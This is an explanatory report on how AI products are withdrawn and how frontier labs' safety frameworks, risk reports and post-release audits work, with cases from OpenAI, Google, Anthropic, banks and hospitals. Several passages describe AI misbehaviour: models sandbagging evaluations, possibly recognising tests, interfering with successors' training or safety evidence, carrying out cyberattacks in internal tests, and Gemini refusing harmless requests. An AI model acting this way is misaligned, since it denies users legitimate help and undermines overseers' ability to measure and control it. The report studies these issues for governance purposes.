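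OpenAI published these figures on the day of release and warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. It wanted feedback on whether an imperfect detector was useful. On July 20, after 170 days, it withdrew the tool because of its "low rate of accuracy". It gave no new figures, so as far as outsiders can tell, the tool's accuracy was the same as OpenAI had announced in January. In 2019 OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. This tool would probably have failed any sensible accuracy threshold.

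OpenAI could have first given its weak detector to 200 teachers, the number of early users it chose for DALL·E 2, to see what they would do with it. Instead it released the tool to everyone, and the false alarms harmed students.

OpenAI withdrew the tool quietly. It added a note to the January post, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023), and the tool's address led to a "page not found" message, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*. The note did not mention the texts people had submitted or anyone accused because of the tool.

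### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two problems with the feature. Google had tuned it to show people of different ethnicities, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players should probably see more than one ethnicity. But Google had failed to allow for requests where such a range was plainly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

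Users found the faults in Google's Gemini image tool. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported many complaints about inaccurate historical pictures, with Elon Musk among the critics. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people three weeks after launch. The day after Morris's report, Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, published an explanation admitting that some images were inaccurate or even offensive. He did not say whether Google would do anything about images people had already made.

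A bigger test would not necessarily have caught Gemini's fault, because even a million requests for pictures of football players would have missed it. The fault appeared readily with the right sort of request, and ten requests for medieval kings would probably have been enough to find it. The furniture shop's leaked address, by contrast, was hard to catch because it happened once in 10,000 conversations.

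Google treated the withdrawal of Gemini's images of people as a pause. In August 2024 it announced in *New in Gemini* that they would return with a newer model, first for paying and business users and only in English. 9to5Google quoted the company as saying that in the intervening six months it had improved its test sets and asked testers to attack the system deliberately, and that it would no longer allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Google planned to add users and languages gradually.

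### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Four well-known cases can't show what is typical. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked more widely for automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. These systems make decisions or help officials make them, for example about benefit fraud or which children are at risk. The researchers asked experts in each country, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

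Public bodies cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot or test and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the authorities may never have used. Most cases had several causes. Doubts among officials or politicians about effectiveness contributed to half of the cases, protest or criticism from civil society to 26, critical journalism to 24 and legal action to 19.

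A newer study, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), suggests that the reasons for abandoning AI systems depend heavily on where researchers look. In a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, Chappidi and Singh found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned, 85% of them after deployment. They also surveyed 28 people who build or oversee AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment. The table counts the factors that contributed to each decision and gives a range where the paper has two slightly different counts.

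| Factor | Incident database (91 systems) | Practitioners (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or others | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Changed priorities or lack of support | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 6 |

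Twelve projects is a tiny sample, and participants came through professional networks. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense because journalists write about systems that discriminate but rarely about problems like a fraud detector that never worked because the team couldn't label its data.

The reason an organisation gives in public for a withdrawal may also be incomplete. Critics worried that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, spread misinformation. But when Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost, according to Chappidi and Singh.

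### Internal audit or outside pressure

None of these studies can establish how often an internal audit leads to a withdrawal, because they depend mostly on cases that became public. Suppose companies withdraw 100 features, 80 after internal audits and 20 under outside pressure. If the public hears about 5% of the internal cases and 90% of the others, it hears about 4 internal cases and 18 others. Internal audits would then seem to account for 18% of withdrawals (4 of 22) instead of 80%.

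The public record can show how withdrawals happen once a system is in use and people object to it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the history of 40 systems that critics wanted to stop, 24 of which had ended in at least one place. They took cases from incident databases, research articles and conversations with experts, and preferred those with enough public documents to build a timeline. They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover that a system exists or does harm, investigate it, spread the news and argue with its owner. The owner or a public authority then decides what to do, and if they decide to stop the system, its shutdown and the aftermath follow.

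In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to stop without a court or a new law forcing it to, but usually someone outside had complained first. Tessa, a chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association, had been available for 15 months when an activist posted its advice to count calories and lose weight. An official of the association accused her of lying. Two days after her post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment, then decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

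Owners could refuse for years to withdraw a system. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use to judge other people, who often don't know the system exists and so can't complain about it.

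Officials cancelled 31 of the public systems in Redden's study after using them. Of these, 17 had drawn critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Many of the reviewers were inspectors general or privacy commissioners, who don't work for the team that runs the system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg took a better approach. It invited independent researchers to evaluate a predictive policing system during a trial, and used their findings when deciding not to adopt the system.

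Amazon's experimental hiring tool is probably the clearest example of a company stopping a system because of problems it found itself. The tool rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of mostly male hires to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". According to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), Amazon abandoned the project after concluding that it couldn't reliably remove the bias. The case became public through a 2018 news report, and Amazon has never published a review of it.

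Of the four companies' features, Microsoft's emotion recognition comes closest to a withdrawal prompted by internal audit, though critics had made the argument first. OpenAI released its detector even though its own tests had exposed the tool's weakness. The most likely explanation is that internal checks stop many projects before release but seldom stop a feature that the public is already using. By then the company has customers and a reputation to protect, and often has no procedure for withdrawing a feature. Most practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no formal process for deciding whether to abandon a system, and respondents described five projects that they thought should have ended but that their organisations continued.

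### What remains after a withdrawal

Switching off a system does not change the decisions it has already influenced. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had been in use, its owner did not review those decisions. For instance, employers did not reread the CVs their software had rejected. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

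Frimpong calls these leftovers "AI debris" and includes in them corrupted records, work routines built around the system, and staff who have lost the skills to work without it. In the most serious example, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned over this in January 2021, but later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong concedes that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is a guess, because nobody outside the company has evidence either way.

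The software may also remain in use after an apparent withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many such cases because the system had been reinstated or was still used elsewhere. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its job-screening product and kept selling the rest. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, its maker, also called PredPol, renamed itself Geolitica. The company continued to supply other cities.

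Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations to follow after withdrawing a system: preserve a record of the decisions it affected, investigate what went wrong, repair the harm, let people challenge their own cases and name somebody responsible for all of this. Every step costs money and may produce evidence for a lawsuit, so Frimpong expects organisations to adopt the checklist only if regulators or large buyers insist on it and whistleblowers are protected.

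## Safety frameworks set conditions for release (2023–2026)

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published on September 19, 2023, set the kind of stopping conditions that OpenAI had never stated for DALL·E 2. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. They began from what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections ready before going further.

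### From a test result to a decision

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process on connected equipment without a human.

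Staff then evaluate the model. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, because an attacker would. Anthropic (2026) admits that in its policy's first year, some evaluations left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to use test methods that overcome sandbagging or to use a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

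Time pressure makes this harder. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers less than a week to check a major model. The newspaper's sources also alleged that many safety tests used earlier versions of a model than the one OpenAI released. This would be serious if true, because a test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

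Even a careful evaluation may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue from those tests that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators see a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold. Of models above it, 99% would pass the quick test, but so would 60% of models below it. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to

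(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.6%.

If it passes, the chance rises only to

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%.

The quick test gave evaluators a lot of information while models failed it, but little once models began to pass. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In doubtful cases, Anthropic has applied the stronger protections.

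Crossing a threshold triggers specific protections. When a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model and, before anyone outside the company can use it, safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's counterpart is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it has applied to the relevant models since May 2025. ASL-3 includes classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content), exemptions for vetted users and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't specify them.

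At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. Naming the people responsible is an improvement on the DALL·E 2 release, but those people have a stake in the release they are judging.

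It also matters who carries out the work that safety frameworks require. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's version of July 8, 2026, OpenAI's of April 15, 2025 and Google DeepMind's of April 17, 2026.

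| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Development, internal use and release | Development, large-scale internal use and release | Development and release, and some large-scale internal use |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, if a model poses significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones | Yes, for models with High hacking ability; at Critical, protections apply during development | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research thresholds |
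| What triggers a new review? | Three to six months passing, release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of a significantly riskier internal one | Each release that the framework covers, with deeper tests from time to time | Signs that a model is nearing a threshold, and new threats after release |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
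| Restricting or withdrawing a released model | Anthropic may pause deployment, and promises to delay it in two situations that depend on competitors | OpenAI reassesses protections after release | Google updates protections after release |

Google's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have reduced the risk enough. A governance body reviews it before release. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels and added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it introduced a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

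The frameworks now place much more emphasis on models that no customer can use. AI companies let their models write code and run experiments, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could interfere with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety. In September 2025, Google extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research ability.

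OpenAI went further after a security incident in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't rule this out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

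OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on its most advanced models. By November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now has safety checks at earlier stages as well as before public release.

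Thresholds with similar names can be very different. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one for AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's applies if AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

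Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a doubled rate of progress by starting from a normal year, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold increase. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, so the increase is 81-fold (9 × 9). On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold rate would mean an increase of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a year. OpenAI's threshold can also be met by a superhuman research agent, and Anthropic's by models that could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost.

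Anthropic changed this threshold again in July 2026. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the progress threshold if AI tools have only restored progress to its usual pace, even if it would have slowed to half that pace without them, because overall progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue. That may be right, but it also means half of a company's progress could come from its own models without triggering this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

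The protections differ as much as the definitions. OpenAI requires only security controls for a model rated High for AI research. It released its first model with that rating in November 2026, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to pause if safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, which says the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

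Anthropic loosened several details before it changed the promise itself. After finishing one round of evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It reasoned that the danger in biology came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly change that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing illustrates a weakness of voluntary rules, since a company can change the standards it has to meet.

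The October 2024 version also said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and that it would say so publicly if it did. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The lists differ most on models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models be able to show that even state-backed thieves couldn't steal them, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself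 plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search those records for problems.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade governments or rivals to act. It added that a single company probably could not achieve some of the protections it expected to need. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest level of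 security it defined, against the most capable state attackers, was not currently possible.

A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Let a be the probability that the company's own models cause a catastrophe in some period, and r the probability that everyone else's do. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − r) = a + r − ar.

A pause removes a but may change the others' risk to r′, for example because weaker rivals now lead. The pause lowers total risk if

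r′ − r < a(1 − r).

With a at 1% and r at 5%, a pause helps unless it raises the others' risk by more than 0.95 percentage points. With a at 0.01%, an increase of just 0.01 percentage points would make the pause counterproductive. So the argument is strongest for a company whose models are already safe, and weakest in the situation the old promise covered, where a company is about to build something dangerous and doesn't have the protections ready. Anthropic could reply that its absence would make rivals much more reckless, but that claim would need evidence, and nobody has measured the effect.

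Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated for the new version, defended it on different grounds. He had himself promoted if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now holds that the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, and that a company does better to set itself public goals to aim for. (He had not yet joined Anthropic when it made the original commitments.)

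The policy's history partly supports Karnofsky. The 2023 version required stronger protections for any model that reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive independently. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this level didn't warrant them, so keeping rigidly to the rule would have misdirected a company's effort. The new approach has also produced results. Anthropic aimed to have, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that would match or beat everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6, 2026. Still, Anthropic chose that goal itself, with "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and nothing obliges it to choose a goal that would delay a profitable model.

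Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits the company with announcing the change before the old rule required it to act. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes trust harder to build, both between AI companies and between companies and governments. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action because the company can change it at any time. He also relays a commenter's objection that it is worrying if Anthropic doesn't trust its own measurements enough to let them trigger a pause.

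In autumn 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, added the abandoned commitment to a list of complaints about Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi praises the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for answering at length. Amodei's reply included examples of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

The charge seems largely fair. A promise to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to be in that situation. The 2024 escape clause is a partial defence, since anyone who read the policy closely could have known about the exception. But it applied only if a competitor had already behaved badly, while version 3.0 made dependence on competitors the general rule.

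Two parts of the promise remain, both for models that have crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong protections, it will match them or delay until it can. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. In any other situation it remains free to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

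Anthropic did slow down later that year. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company was meeting a higher standard it had set itself. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant delay, and Anthropic's willingness to accept it weakens the claim that a company can't usefully slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to set the pace for everyone. A chief executive can also cancel a voluntary delay much more easily than one required by a published rule.

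### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, the part of the three frameworks closest to a continuous audit. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe its models' abilities, the protections in place, the remaining risk and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where its practice differed from the previous report.

Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report before each release. Since July 2026, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic takes the full six months between reports and uses the full 30 days, a change made just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for seven months. The policy requires faster reporting of the most important changes. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within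 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how arguments about risk have replaced fixed lists of protections. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Other claims concern what would happen if these were wrong, including whether monitoring would limit the harm. Anthropic also lists weak points in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It had its own AI model, Claude, review the assessment, which is an odd choice because the argument concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

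According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a 186-page Anthropic report covers two unreleased models, one of which staff were already using heavily. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three models had carried out during internal tests.

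The report also disclosed that for 11 months Anthropic had run its models without bioweapon filters in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). As a result, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The filters were central to the protections it had presented as a condition for releasing its models, and a release check limited to the public product would have missed the lapse. A periodic review that makes a company re-examine its safeguards and publish what it finds is clearly worth having.

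A report would be more useful if outsiders always checked it. Anthropic's policy requires external review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Otherwise, review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

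Independent review can be useful even when the reviewer agrees with the result. In October 2026 Mowshowitz reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had questioned the Risk Report's methods while agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic also commissions an outside compliance check roughly once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

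### Taking back a released model

All these rules are much more detailed about releasing a model than about withdrawing one. Anthropic's 2024 policy clearly required the company to withdraw a released model that turned out to be above a threshold if it could not protect the model adequately even with temporary measures. Users would get a less capable model until the protections were ready. The 2026 policy has no equivalent rule. It calls for arguments about risk and leaves the response to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI and Google mostly write about strengthening protections after release.

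O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the options in *Deployment Corrections*, a paper that borrows from the way computer security teams respond to incidents. They consider cases where a company releases a dangerous model by mistake, or where a model becomes dangerous after release, perhaps because users discover a new way to apply it. The company can then choose from a range of measures, and most of them leave the model running for most people:

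- It can restrict users, by blocking particular accounts or by admitting only those it has vetted.
- It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping the number of requests per hour.
- It can restrict abilities or features, by filtering certain answers, shortening the amount of text the model can handle or removing its access to tools.
- It can prohibit particular uses, such as those in high-risk settings.
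- It can shut the model down, temporarily or for good.

The right measure depends on what has gone wrong. If ten accounts are using a model to write malicious software, the company can block them without affecting other users, although the people behind them may open new accounts. A cap on requests slows an attack that needs thousands of attempts but does little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer. If the model misbehaves without any malicious user, blocking accounts doesn't help, and the company has to remove an ability or shut the model down.

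Shutting down a model is expensive, especially when many customers depend on it. A hospital or a furniture shop that has built a service on the model would lose that service immediately. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to prepare by keeping control over access, giving a dedicated team responsibility for incident plans, and telling business customers beforehand that the company may restrict or withdraw the model. They divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. This is sound advice, for the same reason that the shop should write down its grounds for withdrawal at the proposal stage. A company that first discusses a shutdown during an emergency will do so under pressure from its largest customers. The measures work only for models that the developer hosts.

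The frameworks do constrain companies in some cases. Astra, an OpenAI model, needed stronger protections in 2026 because, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first to reach the Critical level in hacking. But that decision came before release, when a model has no users to disappoint.

### Ordinary features fall outside the frameworks

None of the features that companies withdrew between 2021 and 2024 would have crossed a threshold in these frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A detector that wrongly flags students for cheating doesn't cause severe harm by this definition. A chatbot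 that slowly makes its users lonelier might harm far more people, but it would probably not meet the last criterion because the harm would be gradual and possibly reversible.

Anthropic likewise restricts its policy to the most severe potential harms and deals with others through its usage rules and research on social effects. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation comes slightly closer to everyday products, but it applies to models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This narrow focus is defensible because a safety team that had to review every email assistant would have less time to assess weapons risks, and a threshold needs a fairly definite danger to test for. The companies have also written separate documents to meet new legal duties, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, but those largely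 address the same catastrophic risks.

The frameworks also examine models rather than the features built on them, so they do not assess whether a feature serves its purpose. The same model can run a good order-tracking assistant and a useless detector of AI-written essays, and testing the model's knowledge of biology will not show which one works.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook behind its withdrawal of emotion recognition, instead bases reviews on a product's intended uses. Before development starts, a team has to complete an impact assessment that names those uses and the people they could affect. The team must review the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a use, and before each new release stage. A central office must also review any use that could affect someone's legal status or access to things like jobs and credit, cause injury, or threaten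 human rights.

The Standard also requires a team to act if evidence emerges at any point that a system is not fit for an intended use. The team must either stop advertising that use and tell existing customers about the problem, close the gap, or discontinue the system. This rule covers ordinary failures that the three frameworks ignore, and it applies even when a failure has caused no deaths.

Microsoft still judges its own products, and outsiders rarely see the assessments. The rule's fitness test also wouldn't force Microsoft to withdraw a feature that works as intended but that people no longer need or that costs more than it is worth.

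If the share of customers who write again rose from 12% to 15%, none of the three safety frameworks would require the furniture shop to change its assistant, because mishandling a customer's question is not a catastrophic harm. Microsoft's Standard would require the team to fix the assistant, stop offering it for that use or shut it down, but only if someone had written the 12% into the assessment.

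## Audit after release becomes a legal duty (2024–2026)

US banks and some hospitals were checking ordinary models long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. A model that misjudges borrowers or overlooks infections can do serious damage without approaching a capability threshold, so these banks and hospitals follow models from proposal to retirement. Governments have started turning parts of this practice into law, although much of that law hasn't taken effect yet. US bank regulators, however, loosened their version of the practice in 2026.

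### Banks and the guidance of 2011

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or misused. Banks use models for tasks such as scoring borrowers, pricing loans and looking for money laundering. A third regulator, the FDIC, adopted the guidance in 2017.

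Under the 2011 guidance, a bank kept an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. People who had neither built nor used a model validated it by examining its theory, data and results. The guidance called this "effective challenge", and the challengers needed enough expertise to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed. Once a model was in use, the bank compared its forecasts with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank had to find out whether the model was faulty or the borrowers or the economy had changed. The bank reviewed each model at least once a year and could restrict, rebuild or retire it.

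The regulators replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also rescinded related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities, but according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly.

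So the guidance covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a chatbot that explains loans to customers. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out AI agents for themselves. The regulators are right that rules written for credit scores may fit a chatbot badly, and they plan to ask the industry for information about AI. But a bank knows least about its newest models, so novelty is a poor reason to leave them out of the guidance in the meantime. A bank can still put its chatbot through the 2011 process, and the shop could reasonably copy the inventory and the independent validator.

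### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, runs one of the best-documented hospital schemes. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. This includes formulas that doctors wrote from experience, which, like trained models, can be wrong. The scheme covered 52 models when its designers described it in 2022, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

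Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe four phases:

| Phase at Duke | What happens | Nearest stage at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | The team tests the model on past patients' records | Tests |
| Silent evaluation | The model runs on live data, but clinicians get no alerts | Shadow deployment |
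| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group of clinicians uses it, and Duke compares it with the existing standard | Pilot |
| General deployment | Clinicians use it in normal work, with regular monitoring | General release and continuous audit |

A committee reviews the evidence at checkpoints. The checklist in Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) includes a training plan for staff, screenshots of what they will see and a fact sheet that users can open. The committee may also require an approved research protocol before clinical use.

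At a later checkpoint, teams review whether the tool is still worth having. Duke Health's draft form, *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), calls for a recommendation on whether to proceed, with reasons. The suggested evidence includes a report on how well the tool performs, what it has done for patients and whether clinicians use it. The last item is easy to forget, but an accurate model that everyone ignores costs money and brings no benefit. Teams also have to weigh false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up).

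Duke relies on periodic review by people, so a model could deteriorate between reviews. It's also hard to say how well such schemes work in general. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found many calls for ownership, reporting and plans to shut models down, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them.

### What an outside test found in a sepsis model

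Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

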